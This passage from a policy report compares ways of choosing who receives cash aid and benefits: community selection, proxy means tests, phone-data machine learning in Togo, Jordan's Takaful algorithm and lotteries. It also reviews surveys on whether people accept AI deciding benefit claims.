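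Trust in the local people who chose recipients is the most convincing explanation for the difference between the countries. In Indonesia, leaders and their relatives were about seven percentage points less likely to receive money under a community ranking than under the formula. In Niger, committee members' households were 12 points more likely to be selected than others with similar living standards. The bias was 24 points in the mixed committee's own ranking and 16 in the leaders' ranking. The women's committee's ranking showed no significant bias. Among villagers, 48% said that committee members tried to benefit themselves.

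People who said this were 12 points less likely to want committees again. If their distrust caused the whole gap, removing it would raise support for committees by about 0.48 × 12 = 6 points, enough to cancel the formulas' lead among all residents. But the link between distrust and lower support is only a correlation, and distrustful people might have disliked any method.

The larger payments may explain why Nigerien committees favoured themselves, since $400 is more tempting than $3. Later evidence from Indonesia suggests that payment size isn't the only reason. In *Community Targeting at Scale*, Sumarto, Satriawan and colleagues (2025) studied a larger experiment and a nationwide programme in which villages chose the recipients. In both, villages strongly favoured poorer households, though slightly less than an up-to-date formula would have, and gave extra weight to widowhood and recent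 illness. Some villagers may still have favoured themselves, but not enough to undo the overall preference for poorer households.

Niger's villages may also have been too equal for committees to choose households well. The formulas were more popular than the committees mainly in villages with low inequality, where the committees also made more mistakes. When nearly everyone is poor, neighbours have little basis for choosing one household over another, and any choice can look like favouritism. Committees also tended to overlook households that few people knew, although averaging the three rankings solved that problem.

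Neither experiment tested whether people would accept a formula more readily if they could see how it worked, because neither varied how much residents knew about it. Publishing the formula's weights could reduce suspicion, but it would also show households which possessions to hide. Premand and Schnitzer cite evidence that people have learned to manipulate some such systems.

### When the more accurate list is less welcome

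Alatas and colleagues doubt that the formula's small advantage in Indonesia justifies overruling residents who have a different idea of poverty. Their argument is persuasive when a fixed number of payments is being distributed within one village. But the experiment set each village's share in advance, which stopped the formula from moving money to poorer places. Without that limit, the formula would have been about 20% better than the community methods at selecting the poor. A village meeting can't compare villages in this way, because its members don't know how people live in the next district. An agency could therefore use a formula to divide money between villages and let residents choose the recipients within each one.

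The case for the formula is stronger in Niger, where it was at least as popular as selection by committee and the money may have done more good. Premand and Schnitzer estimate that payments increased food stocks by 20% more, and reduced poverty by 9% more, among households chosen by the proxy means test than among those chosen by committees. These estimates are less reliable than the experiment's other results because they come from comparing changes over time in different kinds of household.

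More accurate prediction of consumption will not help much if the goal is to prevent hunger. A policy note from the World Bank's Sahel Adaptive Social Protection Program (SASPP) reports that once aid has gone to the right areas, most formulas and community methods identify food-insecure households no better than chance. A lottery would then be as accurate as most of these methods and much cheaper, though the vaccine experiment in 14 countries suggests that people would like it less. Niger used public lotteries to choose which villages joined its programme because it considered them transparent.

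The experiments show that poor communities don't reject formulas on principle, and that slightly better accuracy doesn't make a formula popular. They can't show how people would respond to a far more accurate one, because no method in either country came close to finding all the poor. Neither formula ranked households by how much they would benefit, so nobody had to accept losing out to a less needy neighbour who could make better use of the money.

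A newer randomised trial, *Can Participatory Community-Based Targeting Improve Trust and Social Cohesion?*, was due to run from November 2025 to September 2026. It tests whether involving residents in the selection improves their trust in local leaders and makes the process seem fairer and more legitimate. In 2012, Alatas and colleagues suggested using a formula to draw up the list, then letting residents add very poor households it had missed. The Indonesian hybrid instead used the formula to correct residents' choices.

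## Cash aid ranked by algorithm in Togo and Jordan

In Indonesia and Niger, staff had to visit households before a formula could rank them. Togo had no time for that when COVID-19 arrived in March 2020 and lockdowns stopped many people from working. The country had no register of poor households, and its last census, from 2011, had not recorded wealth. On 8 April the government launched Novissi ("solidarity" in the Ewe language), a programme that took applications and sent money entirely by mobile phone. It began with informal workers in and around the capital, Lomé, identified by their occupations in the electoral register. About 510,000 people received money.

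Later that year the government wanted to reach the rural poor. GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to people in poverty, provided about $4 million, enough to pay 29% of the applicants in the areas chosen. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues built an algorithm to select the recipients, which they describe in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (2022).

### From satellite images to phone records

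The researchers first looked for the poorest of Togo's 397 cantons, its smallest administrative units. They used a model that had learned from household surveys in neighbouring countries which features of satellite images go with wealth. These include roofing materials and roads, according to *Using machine learning and mobile phone data* by J-PAL, a research network to which three of the researchers belong. The model estimated the wealth of every square of land 2.4 km across. The researchers averaged these estimates for each canton, giving more weight to squares where more people lived. The programme began in the 100 poorest cantons.

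They then had to find the poorest people within those cantons. In September 2020 Togo's statistics agency interviewed 8,915 phone users there, and the researchers used the answers to calculate a proxy means test with 12 traits. They matched each person's result to phone records from the country's two operators, which showed when and where people called and for how long, but not what they said. The researchers derived about 900 measures from these records, such as how many contacts a person had and how much they called at night. They trained a machine-learning model to predict the proxy means test from these measures, then used it to score every phone user on the network.

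To be paid, people had to be registered to vote in one of the chosen cantons, apply by phone and have predicted consumption below $1.25 a day. Women received about $15.50 a month and men $13, for five months. Payments began in November, two months after the survey. The programme later expanded to the 200 poorest cantons and paid 138,589 people in all.

The model predicted people's scores on a proxy means test, which is itself only an estimate of consumption. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.41 with those scores. If both roughly follow bell curves, the model would put two randomly chosen people in the same order as the test about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Much of this accuracy came from data on where people made their calls, which alone gave a correlation of 0.35.

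### How many of the poorest it missed

Aiken and colleagues compared the model with other ways of choosing the same number of people. For the rural programme, they defined the poorest 29% by the proxy means test. They also simulated a national programme, using an older survey that measured consumption directly. The table shows the exclusion error, the share of the poorest 29% who would have received nothing.

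| Method | Rural programme | Simulated national programme |
|---|---|---|
| Phone model | 53% | 50% |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% | 55% |
| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Farm workers first | 59% | 48% |
| People who spend least on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
| Random choice | 70% | 71% |
| Proxy means test for every household | no data | 37% |

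The phone model cut exclusion errors by 4–21% compared with the geographic options the government had considered. The reduction was 13–21% in the actual rural programme and 4–9% in a simulated national one. The phone model's exclusion errors were 9–35% higher than those of methods that need a full register of households. However, one of those methods, the proxy means test, looks better here than it would in practice because the researchers built and tested it on the same survey.

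A simpler rule, paying farm workers first, might have been good enough. It would have missed 59% of the poorest in the rural programme, six percentage points more than the phone model, but it did slightly better than the model in the national simulation. The government did not consider it. It would still have left out many farm workers, since they made up 41% of the people surveyed and there was money for only 29%. But villagers could have understood the rule and noticed when officials broke it, which they could hardly do with a model that uses 900 measures.

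Most of the exclusion happened before the model ranked anyone. Only about 40% of registered voters in the chosen cantons tried to apply, and 72% of those who tried succeeded, after four attempts on average. The model identified 61% of the poorest people who applied successfully. If the poorest applied successfully at the same rate as everyone else, about 18% of the poorest registered voters received payments (0.40 × 0.72 × 0.61). A perfect model would have raised this only to 29%.

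### Turning errors into welfare

An exclusion error counts the same whether the person left out is starving or just below the cut-off. Aiken and colleagues therefore also estimated how much good each method would do, with a formula that economists often use:

**total welfare = sum over everyone of (y + b)^(1 − ρ) / (1 − ρ)**

Here y is a person's consumption, b is the payment (zero for people who get none), and ρ sets how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. With ρ = 0, a dollar is worth the same to everybody. The researchers used ρ = 3, following an earlier study.

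If a payment adds 50 cents a day, the welfare of someone living on $1 a day rises from −0.5 to −0.222, a gain of 0.278. For someone living on $2, it rises from −0.125 to −0.08, a gain of 0.045. Paying the second person instead of the first wastes 84% of the good the money could have done. With ρ = 1, another common choice, the formula uses logarithms and the same error would waste only 45%. ρ works like a moral weight, and its value here came from economists' convention rather than from anyone in Togo.

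The researchers then fixed the budget at $25.93 per applicant and varied the share of applicants paid. Paying 29% of them, for example, would give each recipient about $89. In the rural programme, the phone model produced more welfare than the other methods the government could have used. In the national simulation, it did about as well as paying everyone in the poorest areas. Every method beat a universal payment if the share of people paid was well chosen.

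This makes Novissi closer to an expected-value allocator than it first appears. Under this formula, an equal payment always does more good for a poorer person, so with accurate data, ranking people by poverty would give the same list as ranking them by benefit. The lists would differ if some people could make better use of the money than others who were equally poor, but the formula rules this out.

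### Fairness among people with phones

Aiken and colleagues also tested whether the model treated different groups alike. One test takes the share of a group that the model selects and subtracts the share that is actually among the poorest 29%. If the model selects 30% of widows but 35% are that poor, the result is −5 points. The other test compares each person's predicted rank with their true rank, to see whether the model consistently ranks some groups as richer than they are.

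The researchers compared groups by gender, ethnicity, religion, age, disability, marital status and number of children. They found only small differences, and women were not more likely than men to be wrongly excluded. No method treated all groups exactly alike, and the geographic methods produced the largest gaps.

GiveDirectly summarised an earlier version of these results under the heading "The A.I. targeting did not discriminate against vulnerable groups". That is true of the ranking but not of the whole programme, because the tests covered only households whose phone numbers appeared in the records. In rural areas, 71% of men but only 33% of women owned a phone, according to the 2018–2019 survey. People could apply on a borrowed phone with their own SIM card, but the model could not score applicants with new cards because they had no call history. This may explain why 27% of the applications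 in November and December 2020 matched no phone records. The voter requirement also excluded refugees and migrants, as the policy platform INCLUDE (2020) pointed out during Novissi's first phase.

### What recipients gained

In *Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces*, Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment with 49,083 people who had qualified, to measure the effect of the money. They randomly chose 27,673 to be paid immediately. The other 21,410 received the same total starting in June 2021, but nobody had told them it was coming.

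A phone survey that May found that the payments had modest benefits. They had raised food security by 0.06 standard deviations, mental health by 0.07 and people's view of their own economic status by 0.04, though the last result was only marginally significant. A gain of 0.07 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the unpaid group to about its 53rd percentile. According to J-PAL's *Mobile Phone Data Compared to Household Surveys*, the effects on food security and mental health were stronger in Savanes, the northernmost region, and the researchers could not explain why.

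The researchers also tried to detect these benefits from phone records alone and mostly failed. The records explained less than 5% of the variation in food security or mental health. An allocator that relied on them could identify people who had long been poor, but not those who were hungry that month or those its payments had helped most.

Neither study's main results cover whether people thought the selection was fair. The trial's survey included questions about people's experience with Novissi, but only people who had qualified took part. About 181,000 people registered in the first three months, and 49,083 qualified. Of the roughly 132,000 who did not, some lived outside the chosen cantons or had no call history, and others were too well off by the model's estimate. The trial was not designed to collect the views of people who did not qualify, so it is weak evidence about Novissi's legitimacy.

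### Jordan's 57 indicators

There is better evidence from Jordan than from Togo on how applicants felt, but much less on how accurate the ranking was. Jordan's government launched its cash programme, Takaful, in May 2019 with loans from the World Bank. The loans supported economic reforms that removed fuel subsidies and raised the sales tax. Takaful was meant to soften the effect of the higher prices, which people who were refused the cash still had to pay.

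Human Rights Watch's *Automated Neglect* (2023) describes how Jordan's National Aid Fund chose recipients. It first removed applicants who failed basic conditions. For example, the head of the household had to be Jordanian, and the family could not own a car less than five years old or a business worth 3,000 dinars ($4,231) or more. An algorithm modelled on a proxy means test then ranked the remaining households by 57 indicators, using an application form and data from 37 government agencies. The fund paid households from the poorest up until it had filled every place. The rest got a message saying they were "not among the poorest".

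In the first half of 2022, more than 400,000 households applied for 120,000 places. Those selected received between 40 and 136 dinars ($56 to $192) a month. A household just above the cut-off could therefore get over $2,000 a year, while one just below it got nothing.

The fund explained some of the indicators. A female head of household, a chronic illness or many children improved a family's chances, while an old car, livestock or high electricity use reduced them. But it refused to publish the full list or the weights, which it said were for internal use and "constantly changing".

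### "It's all random"

Human Rights Watch carried out 70 interviews between October 2021 and April 2023, including 36 with people who had applied for Takaful. It also analysed 395 posts and comments in two Facebook groups. The interviewees were not a representative sample, and people with a grievance may have been more willing to talk. Their accounts still show how particular rules failed.

Some applicants had to misreport their finances to apply. Abdelhameed, who worked in a coffee shop in Amman, earned 250 dinars a month and spent 460, with occasional help from siblings abroad. The online form rejected his application until he lowered the expenses he reported to match his income. The fund said it allowed expenses up to about 20% above income, which in his case was only 300 dinars. Another man, who had been laid off, claimed an income of 300 dinars to get past the form's error message. This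 could have kept him from receiving aid, because the algorithm used the declared income whenever it was higher than its own estimate.

Other complaints were about what the indicators measured. Poor families may use more electricity because their flats are badly insulated and their appliances are old. In Burbaita, a poor village in the south, people needed cars to fetch water but believed that owning one counted against them. One resident registered six or seven of his neighbours' cars in his own name to help them qualify. People manipulated the system even though the weights were secret, because they could guess which possessions mattered.

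One rule was discriminatory by design because it counted only the Jordanian members of a household, and Jordanian women, unlike men, generally cannot pass on their citizenship. The algorithm therefore treated a woman with a foreign husband and three children as living alone, which lowered her chance of being selected and the amount she could receive.

Fourteen interviewees doubted that the selection was sound, and nine of them suspected nepotism or corruption. "It's all random," said Walaa, who had lost her payments although her family had grown. Shahnaz, whose family was eventually accepted, still thought that "people who have connections get money". Human Rights Watch could not verify these suspicions. Edouard Legoupil of UNHCR expects a clear formula to reduce suspicion of favouritism, but Jordan's formula was secret, so a rejected family could not tell whether the cause was its score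 or someone else's bribe. In Lebanon, the consultancy Development Pathways found that Syrians and Lebanese, whether or not they received aid, described targeting by proxy means test as opaque and seemingly based on luck.

Human Rights Watch says the ranking pits households against each other and fuels social tension. Its interviews show plenty of resentment towards people who got the money, but the studies it cites on crime and violence are about other programmes.

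Some people also objected to having an algorithm decide. Eyad, who worked in a shop that helped people apply, thought officials should assess cases individually instead of leaving them to algorithms. But the fund already sent staff to check some homes, in person or by video, and families resented that too. During one video visit, the interviewer asked a couple to point the camera at "something messy" to show they were really in need.

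### Appeals and official replies

The fund received about 100,000 appeals between January and October 2022, and blamed the high number on tighter rules. Human Rights Watch calculates that even if all 107 staff assigned to Takaful had worked only on appeals, each would have had 934 to handle. Many people did not appeal because they did not know they could. In a 2020 survey by the fund and UNICEF, 75% of applicants did not know they had a right to complain about registration. Fatima, a widow with four children, did appeal, and the fund confirmed its decision without explaining it.

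The fund replied that it answered 98% of grievances and that people could get help online, by phone or at its branches. It also said that no single indicator could exclude a family, apart from the limits on new cars and businesses, and that about a quarter of recipients owned cars. This is a fair answer to people who thought an old car had disqualified them, but they had little way of knowing this while the weights were secret. The World Bank called Takaful one of Jordan's "most redistributive and cost-effective" programmes and said that technology could not replace contact between institutions and people.

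Until 2021, a household's rank also determined how much it received. Because people complained that this was arbitrary and confusing, the fund now bases the amount on family size and circumstances such as disability or old age, which families can check for themselves. The algorithm continued to decide who was paid.

Human Rights Watch wanted Jordan to publish the weights, but its main objection was to the goal of finding the poorest. It recommended paying everyone in certain categories, such as children and old people, which would be easier to understand and require less personal data. Development Pathways estimated that a modest package of such payments would cost 280 million dinars in its first year. Paying all 120,000 Takaful households the maximum would cost 196 million a year. A universal programme would therefore need more money or smaller payments, and some of the money would go to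 families who were not poor.

This evidence ends in June 2023. The World Bank expected to release an evaluation of the algorithm the following month, and the fund was still changing the weights, so the ranking may have since become more open or more accurate.

### When the budget reaches one in twenty

Both programmes could pay about three in ten applicants. Humanitarian agencies can often pay a far smaller share. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) examines what happens to a ranking as the money runs out. It compares strict ranking, in which an agency serves everyone in the most urgent category before anyone in the next, with weighted shares, in which every category gets a fixed part of the budget.

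Moon and Guha's example uses the shelter population of a large North American city, where only about 5% can expect permanent housing. If families come strictly before single adults, 5.5% of refugees get housing and 4.4% of other people do. The rule does not mention refugees, but they benefit because they are more likely to be in shelters as families. The gap of 1.1 percentage points may look negligible to an official, but to a homeless person who is not a refugee, it means that refugees are 26% more likely to get a home. Giving families 70% of the places and single adults 30% would reduce that advantage to 13%. Moon and Guha think people judge a system by such relative chances, which is plausible, but they did not ask people whether they do.

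The researchers mention that lotteries may be procedurally fairer but do not model them. A hypothetical town can show how a lottery compares with ranking by algorithm. It has 2,000 households in severe need, where a payment does two units of good, and 8,000 in moderate need, where it does one.

| Payments available | Method | Chance if in severe need | Chance if in moderate need | Total good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
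| 500 | Strict ranking | 25% | 0% | 1,000 |
| 500 | Shares of 70% and 30% | 17.5% | 1.9% | 850 |
| 500 | Lottery | 5% | 5% | 600 |
| 6,000 | Strict ranking | 100% | 50% | 8,000 |
| 6,000 | Lottery | 60% | 60% | 7,200 |

With 6,000 payments to give out, strict ranking does only 11% more good than a lottery. With 500, it does 67% more good, but 8,000 households in genuine need have no chance of being paid. The case for ranking is therefore stronger when aid is very scarce, but more people also have a reason to reject it.

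These figures assume the agency knows who is in severe need. Suppose only half of the households it ranks as severe really are, which is close to Novissi's record of 47% for finding the poorest 29%. Strict ranking would then do 750 units of good with 500 payments, and its advantage over the lottery would fall from 67% to 25%. Some agencies might give up that smaller advantage for a method everyone can see is impartial.

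The public might not welcome a lottery, given how unpopular lotteries were in the 14-country vaccine experiment. But those respondents were comparing a lottery with decisions by experts whose reasons they could understand, while many people in Jordan and Lebanon already thought they were in a secret lottery. An agency could combine ranking with a lottery by grouping households into a few broad bands by score and drawing lots in the band where the money runs out. This would make targeting only slightly less accurate, because a score as rough as Novissi's can barely distinguish the households on either side of a cut-off.

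### An emergency payment and a standing claim

Novissi's rural programme provided temporary emergency aid, and its main advantage was speed. The government was sending money within two months of the survey, whereas one man in Burbaita spent about six months collecting documents for Takaful and received his first payment a year after he applied. J-PAL's overview of phone-based targeting reports that a 2025 pilot in Malawi cut the time needed to deliver aid from nine months to three and a half. People may forgive more errors when the alternative is help that arrives too late, though nobody has shown that Togolese people did.

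Takaful was an ongoing programme that families planned to rely on, so its errors could do more lasting harm. The fund reselected households each year, and some lost their payments without understanding why. Khaled and Manal, a couple in Amman whose money stopped for two months, said they no longer depended on it.

Togo's researchers published their method, their error rates and the measures that most affected the model's predictions, while Jordan's fund kept its weights secret. But Jordanians could more easily find evidence to dispute a score, such as proof that a family had sold its car or that its landlord paid the electricity bill. A woman in rural Togo could not show that her phone calls were those of a poor person, even if she had read the published article, and Aiken and colleagues do not describe any way for her to contest her score.

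That may matter more in future, because J-PAL reports that the Novissi platform is now central to a $29 million World Bank project to build a permanent social protection system. If phone records decided who received a regular benefit, people would have a reason to change how they used their phones, just as people in Burbaita changed the ownership of their cars. The model would also need regular new surveys. When Aiken and colleagues tested it with data about 18 months out of date, it lost nearly all of its advantage over paying everyone in the poorest areas.

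## AI decisions on benefit claims in the United States and Britain

Jordan's fund refused most of its applicants because it could not afford to pay them all. Many benefits in richer countries are entitlements, so everyone who meets the conditions should be paid and claimants do not compete with each other. An AI could decide these claims faster than an official but might reject more people who qualify. An agency that wants to use one must decide how many more wrongful rejections to accept in exchange for a shorter wait. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use*, asked 3,249 people about this trade-off, many of whom were claiming benefits themselves.

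### A faster AI that makes more mistakes

In the first two studies, people read about a series of AI programs and rated each from 0 (they definitely wanted a public servant to decide) to 100 (they definitely wanted the AI). In the third, they chose between pairs of AI programs.

| | United States, February 2022 | Britain, September 2022 | United States, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 987 | 1,462 | 800 |
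| Share claiming benefits | 20% | 48% | 50% |
| Choice | Official or AI | Official or AI | One AI or another |
| Time an official takes | 8 weeks | 4 weeks | 40 working days |
| Time the AI saves | 1–6 weeks | 0–3 weeks | 0–50% |
| Extra wrongful rejections by the AI | 5–30% | 0–20% | 0–50%, on top of a base rate of 30% |

About half the participants in each study answered for themselves. The rest answered as they thought a member of the other group would, so the researchers could test how well claimants and non-claimants understood each other.

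To get a decision one week sooner, the Americans in the first study would on average accept 2.4 percentage points more wrongful rejections, and the British would accept 5 points more. A week was an eighth of the Americans' wait and a quarter of the British wait, so people in both countries accepted about 0.2 points more wrongful rejections for each 1% cut in the wait.

The third study also produced a figure of 0.2, but it used percentages differently, telling participants that a "10% higher chance of false rejection" meant a rise from 30% to 33%. In the earlier studies, "5% more false rejections" could mean either five more in every 100 applicants or 5% more than the officials' own total. Participants may have traded one percentage for another without picturing the weeks or the rejected applicants.

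This makes it hard to turn the answers into a moral weight. If 100 eligible applicants each wait a week less, they save a total of 100 weeks. Accepting 2.4 wrongful rejections in return implies that each rejection is as bad as 100 / 2.4 = 42 weeks of waiting. The British figure implies 20 weeks, and the third study's implies about 130. An allocator needs one weight, and the largest of these is more than six times the smallest.

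### A small gap between claimants and everyone else

In all 56 trade-offs in the first two studies, claimants were less willing than non-claimants to let the AI decide. The gap averaged 5.9 points out of 100 in the United States (range 0.3 to 12.8) and 5.7 points in Britain (range 0.1 to 8.7).

These differences are small. When the British respondents rated an AI that performed exactly as well as an official, their answers had a standard deviation of 28.7 points, five times the gap between claimants and non-claimants. If both groups' answers roughly follow bell curves with that spread, a randomly chosen claimant would be keener on the AI than a randomly chosen non-claimant about 44% of the time.

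The two groups also read different wording, but this probably explains little of the gap. Claimants read that they were applying for a benefit, while non-claimants read that someone else in their city was, and people might want more care taken over their own claim than over a stranger's. However, non-claimants who had to imagine applying themselves gave ratings about as high as other non-claimants did.

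Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to let AI decide claims by 6.4 points in the United States and 4.2 in Britain. They expected claimants to feel almost exactly as non-claimants did. The British participants made this error despite a small bonus for accuracy, 3 pence for each answer within five points of the true average. Non-claimants who had claimed other benefits, knew a claimant or expected to claim soon were not measurably better at predicting claimants' answers.

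British claimants, by contrast, predicted non-claimants' answers to within a point, which fits the researchers' view that claimants understand the majority better than the majority understands them. The American evidence for this view is weaker. Claimants there underestimated non-claimants' willingness by 4.8 points, so both groups were projecting their own opinions onto each other.

### What claimants wanted from an AI

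The third study does not support the explanation that claimants are warier because they have more to fear from a wrongful rejection. The table shows, in percentage points, how each feature changed the probability that people would choose a program, compared with a program that matched the officials on that feature.

| Feature of the AI program | Claimants | Non-claimants |
|---|---|---|
| 10% more wrongful rejections | −12 | −11 |
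| 30% more | −35 | −39 |
| 50% more | −58 | −64 |
| 10% shorter wait | +1 | +6 |
| 30% shorter | +7 | +12 |
| 50% shorter | +11 | +19 |

Large increases in wrongful rejections put off non-claimants slightly more than claimants. The groups differed mainly over speed, which mattered about half as much to claimants as to non-claimants. Judging by these figures, claimants would accept a rise in wrongful rejections from 30% to about 33% in return for halving the wait, and non-claimants would accept a rise to about 35%.

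Claimants' weight on speed was 51% lower and their weight on accuracy 9% lower. If they had just answered less carefully, both weights should have fallen by similar proportions. Dong and colleagues suggest that claimants care about other things, which the study did not describe. People who already receive a benefit may also have little to gain from a faster first decision. The study did not let participants choose a human official, so it cannot confirm that claimants are more reluctant to let an AI decide at all.

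All three studies probably missed the people with the strongest grievance. The British study classed people by whether they received Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes, so it would count someone wrongly refused the benefit as a non-claimant.

### Calibrating to the average respondent

A small gap in ratings can still affect many people. Suppose an American agency has an AI that decides claims four weeks sooner than its officials. Reducing the AI's errors costs money, so the agency stops once the average rating reaches 50, the point of indifference between the AI and an official.

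Suppose also that non-claimants would rate the AI at 62 if it made no more errors than officials, and that claimants would rate it 5.9 points lower. Suppose too that each additional percentage point of wrongful rejections lowers everyone's rating by 1.5 points, which is close to what the first study's results imply. With claimants making up 20% of the sample, the average rating for an AI with no extra errors is 0.8 × 62 + 0.2 × 56.1 = 60.8.

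| Whose rating the agency uses | Rating with no extra errors | Extra wrongful rejections when the rating reaches 50 | Extra people rejected per 100,000 eligible applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-claimants | 62.0 | 8.0 points | 8,000 |
| The average respondent | 60.8 | 7.2 points | 7,200 |
| Claimants | 56.1 | 4.1 points | 4,100 |

If the agency followed the survey average, it would wrongly reject about 3,100 more people than claimants would accept. Surveying more people would not help, because claimants would still be a fifth of the sample. Even if claimants were half the sample, the agency would wrongly reject about 2,000 more people than they would accept. The excess depends on the size of the gap, which varied a lot between trade-offs. With the smallest American gap, 0.3 points, the excess would be about 160 people.

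Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2024) warned in *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders*, an earlier version of the paper, that calibrating to aggregate data "could backfire". They want agencies to involve claimants in designing these systems. The example supports them, but it doesn't show that claimants alone should set the error rate. Taxpayers pay for the benefits and the officials, so they should be heard too. The agency should not treat the average opinion as a neutral compromise, since it is mostly the opinion of people who will never be rejected.

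### When the AI is as good as an official

The British study included an AI that was no faster and no less accurate than an official. People rated it 45.4 on average, slightly below the midpoint of 50. This is *algorithm aversion*, trusting an algorithm less than a person who performs equally well. People also distrust moral advice from AI. The aversion in this study was mild, since deciding half a week sooner would have roughly offset it, judging by the average effect of speed in the study.

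No version of the AI made fewer mistakes than officials, so the studies cannot show whether claimants would still be warier of a system that wrongly rejected fewer people, which is what its supporters would promise. Dong and colleagues point out that officials also make errors and may discriminate. The first two studies took place before ChatGPT was released in November 2022, and when they ran, few people had used an AI that could discuss their circumstances.

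The researchers told some of the British participants that claimants could appeal to a public servant. Participants believed this, but it had no significant effect on their ratings. The margin of error rules out an increase of more than about four points out of 100, but not a smaller one. This is surprising, because the lack of an appeal was a major complaint about Britain's liver score. Perhaps people care little about appeals until they have been refused. They may also doubt that an appeal would work, as applicants in Jordan had reason to. An agency should still offer appeals because they correct mistakes, but it should not expect the promise of one to win people over beforehand.

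Participants also said how their trust in the government would change if it replaced public servants with each AI. The less they wanted the AI, the more trust they expected to lose, with a correlation of 0.77 among claimants and 0.84 among non-claimants. These correlations are high partly because people answered both questions about the same program at the same time. The AI's errors were more strongly related to trust than its speed was, which is more informative than the size of the correlations. Reassurance may do little to restore that trust. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a Belgian experiment by Kleizen and colleagues in which general information about ethical AI had little effect on citizens' trust. Citizens' existing trust in government and AI better predicted their views.

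Past failures give claimants good reason to be wary. Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme wrongly accused hundreds of thousands of people of owing the government money, and some went without food or died by suicide. A judge approved A$475 million in compensation in June 2026, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). The Dutch tax authority, which used an algorithm to score the risk of fraud, wrongly accused thousands of parents of cheating on childcare benefits. Some families had children taken into care. EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) ("Anger among parents and children in the benefits scandal") reports that a promised review of those cases will not go ahead for now.

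### Should the rule apply to Sarah?

Tomlinson, Halliday and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,093 current and former Universal Credit recipients for *Trade-offs in Bureaucratic Justice in Universal Credit*. The survey offers some clues about what else claimants want. It did not mention AI, but one question was about how strictly a rule should be applied, which is relevant to both human and machine decisions.

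In that question, a claimant misses an appointment with the official who oversees her search for work. Under the rules, she must lose some of her benefit unless she had a good reason. After hearing her explanation, the official either imposes the penalty, to treat her like everyone else, or uses discretion and lets her off, although others in similar circumstances have been penalised. Most respondents (68%) found discretion more acceptable, while 32% found consistency more acceptable. Support for discretion was highest among people aged 60 or over, at 80%, and lowest among those under 30, at 56%. It was also higher among people whose disability or ill health limited their daily activities.

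The researchers interpret this as a clear preference for discretion. But discretion always helps Sarah in this story, so some respondents may just have wanted her to keep her money. A fairer test would add a case where the official uses discretion to penalise someone the rule would have spared. Claimants who suspect officials of prejudice might then prefer the rule.

Sparing Sarah also took nothing from other claimants. When an aid agency with a fixed budget makes an exception for one family, another family goes without, and respondents might have been less generous if they had known which family would lose out. People may also want discretion without wanting a human to exercise it, so an AI that could weigh Sarah's reasons might satisfy them better than an official who had to follow a checklist.

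In the second question, respondents imagined reporting a change in their own circumstances. They could have a decision within 24 hours with a "moderate" chance of an error in their payment, or after a month with a "very low" chance. Overall, 56% chose the slower decision and 44% the faster one. Among people whose disability or ill health limited them a lot, 62% chose the slower decision, while respondents from ethnic minorities were almost evenly split.

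This fits the finding that claimants care more about accuracy than speed, but the wording is too vague to show how many errors people had in mind. The close result also suggests that any single setting would displease a large minority. For benefits that everyone eligible receives, an agency could let each claimant choose between a quick automated decision and a slower one by an official, since one person's choice need not stop anyone else from being paid.

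### How much fraud people will accept

A stricter system pays fewer people who do not qualify, but it usually also turns away more who do. Sebastian Jilke and Elizabeth Bell, two American public policy researchers, asked 2,250 people to weigh these errors against each other. They report the results in *What Does the Public Actually Think About the Access-Fraud Tradeoff?*, an article in the public policy scholar Don Moynihan's newsletter. On average, respondents would accept 192 ineligible people getting benefits if less paperwork helped 1,000 more eligible people get them.

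Jilke and Bell conclude that the public is more tolerant of benefits going to ineligible people than politicians assume. For food stamps (SNAP), they put fraud at 1% or less, while about 18% of eligible households receive nothing. The public would readily accept a reform that reached many of those households and let through few fraudulent claims. In an earlier pilot, *Optimal Sludge?*, Sunstein and Gosset (2020) similarly found that an overwhelming majority would let some ineligible people receive benefits so that eligible people could, unless the number of ineligible people was very high.

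As a moral weight, however, the answer is much less generous than it sounds. If helping 1,000 eligible people is worth at most 192 mistaken payments, then one mistaken payment is as bad as leaving out 1,000 / 192 = 5.2 eligible people. Let p be the probability that a claimant is eligible. An AI that maximised expected value with this weight would pay only if

**p > 5.2 × (1 − p)**

which means that p must be above 84%. It would refuse someone who was 80% likely to qualify.

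The researchers varied what they called the benefit, and Republicans' answers changed dramatically:

| Respondents and benefit | Ineligible people accepted per 1,000 eligible | Probability of eligibility needed for payment |
|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 192 | 84% |
| Republicans, unemployment insurance | 107 | 90% |
| Republicans, food stamps | 16 | 98% |
| Republicans, "welfare" | 3 | 99.7% |

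Democrats and independents gave similar answers whatever the programme was called. Some of the variation among Republicans may reflect a real belief that unemployed workers deserve more help than other claimants. But "welfare" is a general word for programmes that include food stamps, and changing the word alone made a fivefold difference. If an agency took its weights from such a survey, the number of people it refused would depend on how the questions were worded.

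Respondents were also closely divided on how they would vote, with 1,021 opposed to reducing the paperwork and 941 in favour, according to Route Fifty's *How governments can balance fraud prevention with benefit accessibility*. Supporters were more likely to say they would pay extra tax to get their way. A majority can therefore oppose a reform even when the average respondent's stated tolerance for fraud seems to favour it.

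### Choosing whose claim to check

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions told Parliament in October 2026 that it does not use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). A month later it was testing a model that picks Universal Credit claims for staff to review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). The two statements are compatible because staff make all the decisions, and a review checks whether a claim is correct without accusing anyone of fraud.

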